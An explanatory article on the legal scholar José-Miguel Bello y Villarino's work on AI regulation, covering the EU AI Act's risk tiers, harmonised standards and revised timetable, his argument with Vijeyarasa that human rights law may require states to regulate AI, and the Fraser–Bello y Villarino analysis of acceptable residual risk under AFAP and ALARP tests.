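# José-Miguel Bello y Villarino on AI regulation and risk management law

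## His career and the law behind his work

José-Miguel Bello y Villarino is a Spanish legal scholar and diplomat who studies how law should deal with the risks of artificial intelligence. He is a Senior Research Fellow at the University of Sydney's law school and is on leave from Spain's Diplomatic Corps. His writing on AI is mostly about whether governments have to regulate it, how much danger a lawful system may still pose, and how governments should treat technical rules that no parliament voted on. His main legal example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

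### From diplomacy to AI law

Bello y Villarino studied law and political science at Santiago de Compostela. He then took master's degrees in law at the College of Europe in Bruges and at New York University, and in international relations at Spain's diplomatic school in Madrid. The University of Sydney's *José-Miguel Bello y Villarino biography*, written while he was a doctoral student there, also lists work for the Commission and the Council of the EU, and diplomatic postings in South-East Asia, Central America, West Africa and Eastern Europe. Immediately before Sydney, he was deputy head of mission in Islamabad, the second-ranking job in an embassy.

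His doctorate was on corruption and international law. He spent part of it at Harvard Law School on a Fulbright-Schuman scholarship, and the *Harvard International Law Journal* accepted his article on international anti-corruption law. By then he was already working on AI. SRAP's *José-Miguel Bello Villarino*, a profile from an association of Spanish researchers in Australia and the Pacific, describes his focus as the risks that AI systems create in operation, which he studies by comparing legal systems. It also mentions that his AI work won an early-career prize, the first Scotiabank Global AI + Regulation Emerging Scholar Award. The profile says his years as a diplomat and international civil servant drive his scholarship and explain its search for "feasible" solutions. That seems a fair description of his AI work, which deals at length with what a government could adopt.

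He does this research partly through the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), an Australian research centre that spans several universities. ADM+S's *José-Miguel Bello y Villarino* currently lists him as an Associate Investigator there.

### The anti-corruption fellowship

Since 2025 he has been working on corruption and AI together. He holds an Early Career Industry Fellowship from the Australian Research Council, a government funder of university research. His partner in the fellowship is the New South Wales Independent Commission Against Corruption (NSW ICAC), created in 1988 to investigate and prevent corruption in the state's public sector.

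Anticorruption agencies now rely on warning signs, audits (random or aimed at risky areas), information from existing investigations, and whistleblowers, who often suffer greatly for speaking up. The University of Sydney's *AI & Anticorruption* calls these methods inadequate because low-level corruption that has spread through a system can go unnoticed for years. An AI system might find patterns that no single complaint or audit would reveal. Someone still has to decide which data it may use, which patterns count as a warning, and how to present the results so that an official can act on them sensibly. The Australian Research Council's *AI & Anticorruption* (2024), the public record of the grant, lists A$488,687 in funding for the project and promises a "legal and policy roadmap" on those points.

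Sources give slightly different dates. The grant record lists July 2024 to June 2027, ADM+S dates the fellowship 2025–2027, and SRAP expected the project to finish by December 2027. SRAP also reported that the money would let several ICAC staff complete research degrees.

The project appears to have published no paper or report of findings by early December 2026. Its most visible result is a public session at an event of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, on 23 March 2026, where Bello y Villarino spoke alongside two ICAC officers. The OECD's *Knowledge Partner Session 02* (2026) describes work on "institutional risk appetites for AI", meaning how much risk an agency is prepared to accept from these systems, and on the rules under which government buys them. This is broader than the 2024 plan described in the grant record, which was about using AI to detect corruption. The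 session description covers government AI in general, from design to decommissioning, with the aim of building in safeguards against corruption. It is hard to tell from outside whether the detection tool is still the centre of the project.

*AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) examined whether Australian federal agencies were publishing the statements about their use of AI that government policy had required since February 2025. Many statements were hard to find. Thirty entities had no identifiable statement at all, according to the page *Jose-Miguel Bello y Villarino* in APO, an Australian catalogue of policy research. The three researchers had published early results in October 2025 in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, 2025), which noted that the government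 had wanted to build public trust without legislating. The findings are therefore a small test of how well a rule works when ignoring it has few consequences.

APO also lists him on several submissions to Australian government and parliamentary inquiries. Some have a dozen or more authors, so they are poor evidence of his own views.

His work on AI addresses three questions. The main text on whether states must regulate AI is *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State* (2022), in which Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa argue from the duty to protect, a state's obligation under human rights law to prevent and remedy harm to rights, including harm by private parties. The main text on how much risk a lawful system may still carry is *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), in which Henry Fraser and Bello y Villarino defend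 a standard of reasonableness, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on an activity's usefulness. The main text on who writes the rules in practice is *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he wrote alone. It uses the term "para-regulation" for norms that are not law and are not presented as law, but set boundaries for later law.

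### Law, treaty and standard

All three texts depend on a distinction that newcomers can easily miss, because laws, treaties and technical standards on AI often use nearly the same words.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds the people and companies it covers in every member state without the need for a national statute. Authorities can fine a company that breaks it.

In September 2024 the United States and the EU signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In a commentary listed on his author page at the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, Bello y Villarino called the signing "a first step on the long road to global AI regulation". Global regulation will take time partly because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and signing one places no duties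 on companies. A state has to ratify the treaty and then, usually, pass or adapt its own laws. A summit declaration does even less, because it binds no one. Bello y Villarino described the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England as "good optics, less substance".

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. Committees of experts, many from industry, write standards, and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish them. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company may do so because customers expect it, a contract requires it, or it brings a legal benefit. In the last case, the distinction between standards and law becomes less clear. EU product law has offered such a benefit for decades, and the AI Act adopts the same method.

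### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The Act bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring and AI that manipulates people into harming themselves. It allows high-risk AI systems, the next tier, only if they meet set requirements, because they can affect safety or fundamental rights. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining software faces few or no obligations under the Act. General-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build products, have separate rules.

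An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists the sensitive areas of use. According to *Compliance with the AI Act*, a guide from the data-protection consultancy The DPO Centre, these are education and employment, policing and the courts, migration and border control, biometrics, critical infrastructure and essential services. Annex III also lists credit scoring of individuals. Under the product route, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the law in question requires an outside check.

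Take a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is high-risk because employment is in Annex III. The firm is the "provider" and the employer who uses the software is the "deployer". Before selling it, the provider must:

- run a risk management process for the whole life of the system, and judge the residual risk (what remains after measures to control it) to be acceptable;
- check that the data used for training and testing are relevant and representative, and look for bias in them;
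- write technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs its own operation;
- give deployers instructions they can understand, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider of the applicant-ranking tool then checks for itself that the tool meets these requirements. It signs a declaration that the system conforms, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles, and enters the system in an EU database. No outside inspector reviews the system first. The same procedure applies to nearly all the systems listed in Annex III. Biometric systems are a partial exception, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied the relevant standards in full. AI inside regulated products goes through the procedure set by the law for that product, which often involves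 an outside body.

### What a harmonised standard does

The requirements in that list are loose. "Suitable" accuracy for a tool that ranks job applicants could mean many things, and a provider assessing its own compliance wants to know which an authority will accept. Harmonised standards are supposed to settle this. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard for particular requirements of the Act. Their committees draft it and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard gets what Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes as "a presumption of conformity with the relevant AI Act obligations".

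The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can still rebut it by showing that a system falls short. A provider may also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. I expect most lawyers would say that few providers will want to, because it costs more and is less certain to succeed.

The Court of Justice of the EU has moved towards treating these documents as law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) it held that a harmonised standard for building materials formed part of EU law, although a private body had written it and nobody had to follow it.

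If the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can write substitutes, called common specifications. The AI standards are late, so the Commission has a reason to consider writing some.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed them. According to its opening recitals, it did so because the standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

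The Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of compliance support, including standards, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Under the Commission's version, slow work in a standards committee could have delayed those duties, at least for a time.

| High-risk systems | Legal basis | Original date | Present date |
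| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing | Article 6(2) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU laws in Annex I, and their safety components | Article 6(1) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Guidance from the European Commission confirms the December 2027 date for Annex III systems and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the Act's full roll-out. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, links the August 2028 date to the product-based systems of Article 6(1) and Annex I.

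Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most transparency duties followed in August 2026, when enforcement also began. Systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text were given more time if they were on the market before then. Their providers had until 2 December 2026 to meet the transparency rules for such output, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart from a privacy think tank.

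The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component" so that it excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. It lets the Commission switch off particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. And it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose makers never intended that use, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are enough if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. So even this outright ban leaves room for argument about how much prevention is enough.

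For high-risk systems, that argument has barely started in practice. No provider has to meet the requirements yet, and no court has ruled on how much residual risk they allow. The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk is also late. It was due in February 2026, but the Commission only opened a consultation on drafts in May and closed it on 23 July, according to *AI Act*, a tracker by the law firm Arendt. The new dates will also not apply to many systems, because the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

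## Must states regulate AI?

While the EU was still debating the AI Act, Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa (2022) knew of no other attempt at a comprehensive AI law, only a narrower bill in Brazil. Other scholars had mostly asked how AI affects human rights. In *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State*, the two asked whether human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI. If it does, "wait and see" could itself be unlawful.

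They were thinking mainly of ordinary uses of AI. In their view, misuse by authoritarian regimes may be the worst prospect, but everyday AI will reach more people in more countries.

### From a 1966 treaty to a duty to legislate

The argument starts from Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976. A state that has joined must adopt "such laws or other measures as may be necessary" to give effect to any Covenant right that its existing measures do not protect. It must also provide an effective remedy to anyone whose rights are violated. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant reads these duties as covering harm by private parties. Under this duty to protect, which is settled law, a government that never discriminates can still breach the treaty by letting employers discriminate.

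Harm can now come from an AI system that no person fully controls, and officials may treat its output as better than their own judgment. A state therefore has to ask whether its laws could prevent or remedy such harm. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa call this a procedural challenge because it comes before any debate about which rights AI threatens, and they doubt that states have met it. They then argue that the duty to protect requires adequate legislation, not just policies, which would put a state with no binding rules in breach.

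They do not ask every country to copy the AI Act. A regulator that makes rules only for the sectors that need them could be enough.

### Three cases from women's rights

The New Zealand company FaceMe built Nadia, a virtual assistant, for Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency. It was meant to answer questions from hundreds of thousands of people in the disability scheme, in speech or writing and in 32 languages. Trials were due to begin in mid-2017, but by September 2021 the project had stalled or ended, probably because the government thought it too risky. Nadia's designer traced its purpose to the UN disability convention, which calls for accessible communication. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa object to its voice, which was that of the actor Cate Blanchett. They argue that a helpful female voice, heard in millions of conversations, may strengthen the idea that women are there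 to assist, and they ask whether anyone would have chosen Blanchett to give emergency instructions at a nuclear reactor. This is the weakest of their cases, because they admit that the harm is hard to quantify and Nadia never reached the public.

VioGén is a much more serious case. Spanish police use it to estimate the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be attacked again, and the rating affects how much protection she gets. Officials accepted its recommendations in about 95% of cases, according to a 2018 Interior Ministry study cited in the article. VioGén is officially only there to support a human decision, but if officials almost never depart from its recommendations, it becomes hard to distinguish supporting the decision from making it.

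The version in use in 2022 relied on conventional statistics. Researchers tested a machine-learning replacement that did better, perhaps by 10 or 15 percent. If that improvement held outside the tests, 60,000 to 90,000 of the 600,000 women in the database would get better assessments. This possibility complicates the case for caution, because a state that delays a better tool also leaves people less protected.

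Stefany González Escarramán could not get a restraining order against her former partner because of a VioGén risk assessment, and he later murdered her. In 2020 Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, ordered the state to compensate her family.

The third case is a website that the article doesn't name, to avoid promoting it. A user uploads a photograph of someone's face, checks some samples and receives pornography with that face on another person's body. By one estimate, more than 95% of deepfake videos online in 2019 were pornographic, and the targets are mostly women. Because the product exists to violate rights, there is no competing right to weigh.

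The EU has since banned such tools through the Digital Omnibus, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Criminal law in New South Wales already covered altered intimate images, but a prosecution comes after someone has made or shared one. The EU ban targets the system itself, though it will be harder to enforce against an anonymous operator with no staff or money in Europe.

### VioGén since 2022

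Spain introduced VioGén 2 in October 2024 and a new police protocol for it on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The new version has extra risk indicators and, in the government's account, better calibrated algorithms. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) reports that the Interior Ministry also dropped the "no risk" category, required officers to collect information about context in interviews, and introduced personal protection plans. These changes should make protection depend less on the score alone. The 95% figure predates these reforms, so it cannot show whether officers now exercise more judgment.

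The machine-learning model may never have been put into use. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* still describes VioGén as "an actuarial risk assessment model", which combines expert knowledge with statistics.

Critics often point out that of 247 women murdered after a police assessment, 55 had been rated at low or negligible risk. Sanz Gallardo concludes that the tool fails in critical situations. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star, gives the ministry's figure that about 0.03% of 814,000 reported victims since 2007 had been murdered after an assessment. The 55 cases are weaker evidence than they look, because when murders are this rare, even a good tool will miss some among the many women it rates as low risk. A fair test would compare the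 death rates at each risk level.

Outsiders have trouble running such a test. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, describes repeated offers since 2018 to conduct a free, confidential internal audit. Sanz Gallardo reports that police and judges cannot see the formula or the weights.

Pressure on the ministry grew in late 2026. In October the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating, López Quiroga (2026) reported in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*. That share alone does not prove that the ratings are too low. Even an accurate rating does little good if the protection that follows it fails. In November the system had 106,992 active cases, and Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, counted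 eight victims who had restraining orders when they died.

On 1 December the interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The ministry had studied dozens of murders and attempted murders to find new risk factors. Borraz (2026) explained in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the next government will have to put the protocol into effect, because the ministry belongs to a caretaker government.

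Spain runs VioGén largely through ministerial instructions under a 2004 statute. The AI Act's high-risk list includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, but lawyers could dispute whether an actuarial model counts as AI. Even if it does, VioGén would have until August 2030 to comply.

### Eight questions for a state

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa turn the cases into eight questions that a state should ask about its own law. They fall into four themes:

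- **Whose rights come first.** VioGén protects women partly through measures that restrict accused men, and it can affect their children too. The state has to decide openly whom to favour. It must also consider people who belong to several vulnerable groups. González Escarramán was an immigrant and a woman of colour, and a model cannot take account of facts that are missing from its data.
- **When a machine should take over, and who watches it.** A state needs criteria for replacing a human process, such as cost, accuracy or the protection of the worst-off. Someone then has to check the system regularly, including for harm to people it was never meant to serve.
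- **Harms that existing law may miss.** One stereotyped voice assistant is a small matter, but a whole country's worth may not be. Other harms, such as mass-produced fake pornography, barely existed until the technology made them cheap.
- **When and where to act.** The state must decide whether to ban some uses in advance or wait and offer a remedy, and whether it can cooperate with other states against a website abroad.

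Deciding whom to favour is the hardest of these. The two distrust simple cost–benefit sums when a small group bears most of the harm.

### The case for waiting

Most technology companies prefer self-regulation, at least at first. Lawmakers who act early may misunderstand a technology and delay its benefits, such as those of the better VioGén model. Voluntary rules can also become law later. Vijeyarasa has herself written about the potential of self-regulation in the fashion industry. The authors reply that companies cannot settle questions about AI risk alone, because the effects reach so many other people. That is a good reason for public oversight, but it leaves open when a government knows enough to write a rule.

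A second view is that existing liability law is enough. Courts can apply negligence, discrimination and administrative law whatever technology caused the harm, and some have. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that a welfare surveillance system violated human rights. In 2021 an Australian court approved a A$1.8 billion settlement over Robodebt, the government's automated system for reclaiming welfare payments. The González Escarramán judgment also supports this view, although it came too late to help her.

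Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa answer that most private-sector scandals have had no comparable result. They also argue on moral grounds that AI law, like criminal law, should declare what society will not accept, which compensation alone cannot do. Finally, they doubt that anyone has checked whether existing law can deal with the harms. But if nobody has checked, nobody has shown that a particular country's law falls short either.

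Others want governments and companies to make the rules together, because companies have the expertise and many of them operate across borders. Their best example is the Toronto Declaration of 2018, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. But the Declaration includes a call for states to protect people from discrimination "including through binding laws". On this evidence, partnership may help in writing good rules but can't replace them.

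### Is inaction a violation?

The two write in their abstract that the absence of adequate regulation "may itself be a violation" of human rights norms, but in their conclusion they write that a state's failure to make binding rules "is, in itself, a violation". Their argument supports the weaker claim in the abstract much better than the stronger one in the conclusion.

The wording of Article 2 is a problem for the claim that only legislation will do for AI. It requires a state to act only where existing measures leave a right unprotected, so someone must identify a gap before they can show a breach. The state may then fill that gap with "laws or other measures", which could include inspections, training or ministerial instructions like Spain's. Three cases are not enough to show that AI needs legislation instead.

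The authors also allow states a broad margin of appreciation, meaning leeway to judge whether and when AI risks are well enough understood to need rules. A state can therefore lawfully decide to wait, provided it has looked at the problem. The authors point out that human rights law has treated a failure to regulate as a breach before, so a duty to regulate AI is not far-fetched. But the precedents do not establish that a country without an AI statute is in breach.

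A narrower duty seems defensible, under which a state must examine whether its law can prevent and remedy harm from AI, and must legislate if it finds a serious gap that nothing else will close. A government that has never examined its law would fail the first part. One that knew about the deepfake website and had no usable law against it would probably fail the second part. It is hard to see how Nadia's voice could put Australia in breach of either part.

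Even a clear duty may have little force. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, finds human rights law useful because it gives meaning to words such as "fairness", for which one computer scientist counted at least 21 definitions, and provides shared rules when companies might otherwise look for the laxest country. But Su calls international enforcement beyond stigma "nonexistent", although regional systems such as Europe's may do better. A domestic court can stop a harmful system, as one did when an Arkansas algorithm drastically cut nursing care for severely disabled people. That helps only where courts work well, and governments with weak courts may also be the most inclined to ignore the duty.

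### Reporting to the UN

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa accept that some states are not ready to legislate. As an interim step, they want UN human rights bodies to make every state report on how ready it is to deal with AI. States would report through existing procedures, namely the Universal Periodic Review, in which they examine one another's human rights records, and the reviews by the committees that monitor each treaty. The eight questions would provide the framework for these reports. Committees could recommend better laws, and states could learn from one another. Using several committees should also help catch conflicts between the interests of different groups. Experts on disability might see mainly the benefits of a system like Nadia, while experts on women's rights would notice its female voice.

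The proposal fits the narrower duty well because under it a state would show that it has examined its own law. But a report can become a formality. Su warns that human rights monitors already tend to mistake good scores on required indicators for compliance, which can displace debate about the underlying problem. Australian agencies' patchy record on AI transparency statements is a discouraging precedent.

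### Bletchley and the Council of Europe treaty

The 2022 article also suggested that a new treaty might be necessary, though states need not wait for one. In the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, Bello y Villarino described the 2023 summit's declaration as a collection of "commonplace platitudes". He thought it added nothing to a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that 193 states had adopted two years earlier. He had more hope for a separate agreement in which ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on testing leading companies' models, but thought its success would depend on how quickly governments acted and whether the companies really cooperated.

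In the Lowy Institute's *A first step on the long road to global AI regulation* (2024), Bello y Villarino valued the Council of Europe's Framework Convention because the United States and the EU had agreed on minimum rules under which governments must assess the risks of public-sector AI and may consider bans or moratoria. He also noted that the treaty has no proper enforcement regime and leaves out national security and defence. For private companies, states need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. That is a large concession if the main worry is the duty to protect, which matters most when private parties, such as the deepfake website, cause the harm.

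A state can go further and apply the treaty's full principles to companies. Norway has declared that it will, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead.

The commentary gave 2025 as the expected year for the treaty to enter into force, but it had not done so by late October 2026. It had 21 signatories by then, including Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three member states.

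Australia helped negotiate the treaty, and Bello y Villarino argued that signing early could speed up its domestic reforms and give it more influence abroad. He wrote that if the country wanted AI use to respect human rights, it was "hard to see any serious argument for delay", but Australia had still not signed two years later.

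## How much risk may remain in a lawful AI system?

A state that regulates AI without banning it has to accept that some lawful systems will do harm. A hiring tool will turn away some good applicants, and a diagnostic tool will miss some tumours. The law therefore needs a way to tell when a provider has done enough. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce each risk and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

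Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, and Bello y Villarino addressed the problem in a 2021 working paper, *Where Residual Risks Reside*. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the acceptability test in detail. Their full article, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, came out in August 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act's final text. In it, they argue that the Commission's test was unworkable and that Parliament's was better because it allowed for reasonableness.

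### The three drafts

In the Commission's 2021 proposal, Article 9(4) allowed a system only if any residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, was "judged acceptable". To meet this standard, a provider had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP) through design and development. It then had to add controls for the risks it could not eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The proposal did not mention cost. On a narrow reading, a provider would have to take every precaution that lowered the risk, however expensive it was and however small its effect.

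The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to narrow the risks providers had to deal with to those that were "most likely to occur" and that providers could reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought "most likely to occur" was perhaps too narrow. It could exclude a rare disaster.

Parliament went further and limited the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" risks and "appropriate and targeted" measures. It wanted providers to weigh those measures against the system's potential benefits, and it replaced AFAP with "as far as technically feasible". Residual risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with help from experts and outside stakeholders where relevant.

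### What happened with medical devices

Much of the Commission's wording came from EU law on medical devices, where the meaning of "as far as possible" (AFAP) had already been disputed. Device makers follow the ISO 14971 standard to manage risk. Its 2009 edition treated AFAP as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so makers could consider cost as long as they gave safety much more weight. The Commission objected in 2010, and under the 2012 European edition, makers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

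This left makers uncertain about "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale, according to the industry group for notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices. In a 2020 trade article, some consultants offered a way round the rule, telling firms that wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this as advice to hide the cost–benefit analysis.

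The quotation is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. The scope section of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), a later edition of the same standard, excludes business risk management, so a firm might keep a separate file on business risk without hiding anything. One trade article also cannot show how common concealment was. The notified bodies' complaint is better evidence, because they had to apply the rule.

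EU device law has since become more flexible. The 2017 regulation defines AFAP as reducing risk without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. The Commission copied the AFAP wording into its AI proposal but left out that definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino could not find out why but inferred that the Commission wanted the narrow reading.

### Why the "state of the art" is no stopping point

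In practice, device makers show that they have reduced risk as far as possible by demonstrating that their measures are state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to do the same, because the Commission's Article 9(3) required them to take the state of the art into account, "including as reflected in relevant harmonised standards".

The Commission's draft request to the standards bodies defined the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time". That could mean the safest design that current technology allows, or just what competent firms usually do. It is also unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or define it. If they define it, the test is circular, because a provider has done enough once it meets a standard that requires what providers already do.

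Fraser and Bello y Villarino suspected that the phrase meant little more than good industry practice. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), written by a joint committee of two European standards bodies, later supported them by explaining in a note that the phrase covers whatever is now "generally accepted as good practice in technology".

Industry practice can change for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In early 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, because it did not want to fall behind OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that Google may have been too cautious before. They object that a company made the change for commercial reasons, and that other firms' legal duties could change as a result.

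### Reasonableness and ALARP

Courts have long had to decide when someone has taken enough care. In common-law negligence they consider four factors:

1. how likely the harm is;
2. how severe it would be;
3. what the precautions would cost;
4. how far the precautions would make the activity less useful.

Legal writing in France and Germany mentions the same factors, though civil-law courts rely on them less. Judges rarely quantify them, and mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the risk and the effort made to reduce it.

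The fourth factor, the system's usefulness, is the easiest to overlook. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Similarly, a safeguard that made a medical triage tool less accurate could hurt the patients it was supposed to protect. But if a product does little good, its residual risk may be unacceptable even after the provider has taken every possible precaution.

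Fraser and Bello y Villarino want safety to count for more than cost. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a possible compromise between the Commission and Parliament. Under ALARP, a firm can refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English courts developed this test in cases such as *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949).

An invented example shows how the tests differ. Suppose a precaution would cost €500,000 and prevent €200,000 of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Narrow AFAP requires the precaution because it reduces the risk. Plain cost–benefit analysis does not, because the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. If a cost is grossly disproportionate under ALARP once it exceeds three times the expected harm prevented, the limit is €600,000, so ALARP also requires the precaution.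 If the precaution cost €900,000, narrow AFAP would still require it but ALARP would not.

| Test | Most the provider must spend | Precaution costing €500,000 | Precaution costing €900,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow AFAP | No limit | Required | Required |
| Plain cost–benefit | €200,000 | Not required | Not required |
| ALARP, factor of 3 | €600,000 | Required | Not required |
| ALARP, factor of 5 | €1,000,000 | Required | Required |

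The last row is included because the factor can vary, and some safety regulators accept a greater disproportion as the risk grows. A 20% chance of losing €1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing €200 million both have an expected harm of €200,000, but the larger loss may be impossible to repair, and estimates of very rare events are often badly wrong. A higher factor leaves more room for error. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, which poses some unlikely but very grave risks.

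### Objections to balancing

Companies have a reason to abuse a balancing test, because they save money whenever they resolve a doubt in their own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that the law should resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution, as ALARP does. This only partly solves the problem, since the provider also supplies the estimates. If the provider in the example estimated the expected harm at €150,000, the limit would fall to €450,000 and the provider could skip the €500,000 precaution. Most providers of systems in the Act's sensitive areas of use will assess themselves, so an outsider might not see their estimates before the products go on sale.

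Legitimacy is a harder problem. Judges find it difficult to weigh rights against costs even though they have constitutional authority to do it, and an engineer who decides how much discrimination is tolerable in a hiring tool has no such authority. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection, but they argue that requiring risk to be reduced "as far as possible" (AFAP) does not avoid it. Risk reduction has to stop somewhere, so AFAP leaves the decision to whoever defines the state of the art. In practice, technical committees define it, and they are made up largely of industry insiders and have little experience of human rights.

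The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also warned that the AI Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to the European standards bodies. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. A committee can test how much weight a ladder will hold without settling any political question, but it has to settle one to test whether hiring is fair.

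Fraser and Bello y Villarino want a regulator with political legitimacy, such as the AI Office, to guide these judgments with input from the people affected. If the standards did not protect rights well enough, the Commission could also replace them with its own common specifications. Either step would give the general rules more authority, but an engineer would still have to apply them to a particular product.

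Another argument for AFAP is that it sounds strict. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that it signals Europe "will not tolerate cowboys" and may discourage selfish cost-cutting. They doubt it would have these benefits in practice, because firms may pretend to meet an impossible standard. The evidence from medical devices is thin, so the extent of such pretence is uncertain.

### Unknown and catastrophic risks

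Bello y Villarino had himself raised another objection in a 2022 article on human rights, where he and Vijeyarasa warned that balancing fails when risks are unknown or catastrophic.

ALARP partly addresses the warning about catastrophes. If experts can estimate the probability of a disaster even roughly, a high disproportion factor will justify very expensive precautions. But a provider could take every proportionate precaution and still be left with an intolerable risk. Safety regulators therefore often set a ceiling on risk, above which an activity is not allowed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino similarly say that a system should stay off the market if its remaining risk is intolerably high relative to its benefits.

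ALARP does very little about unknown risks. A harm nobody has thought of adds nothing to the expected harm in the calculation, even if expected harm is multiplied by three. Resolving uncertainty in favour of precaution helps when a provider knows what it is uncertain about. Otherwise, testing and monitoring after release are more useful because they can reveal the harm.

### What the EU adopted

The test is now in Article 9(5). The table compares the earlier drafts with the 2024 text, as given in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act.

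| Point | Commission, 2021 | Proposed change | Adopted text, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Council: those "most likely to occur"; Parliament: "reasonably foreseeable" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable", 9(2)(a) |
| Limit on the risks covered | None | Council: only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce | Council's limit, 9(3) |
| Kind of measures | "Suitable" | Parliament: "appropriate and targeted" | Parliament's wording, 9(2)(d) |
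| Proportionality | Not mentioned | Parliament: "appropriate and proportionate implementation" | "Appropriate balance", 9(4) |
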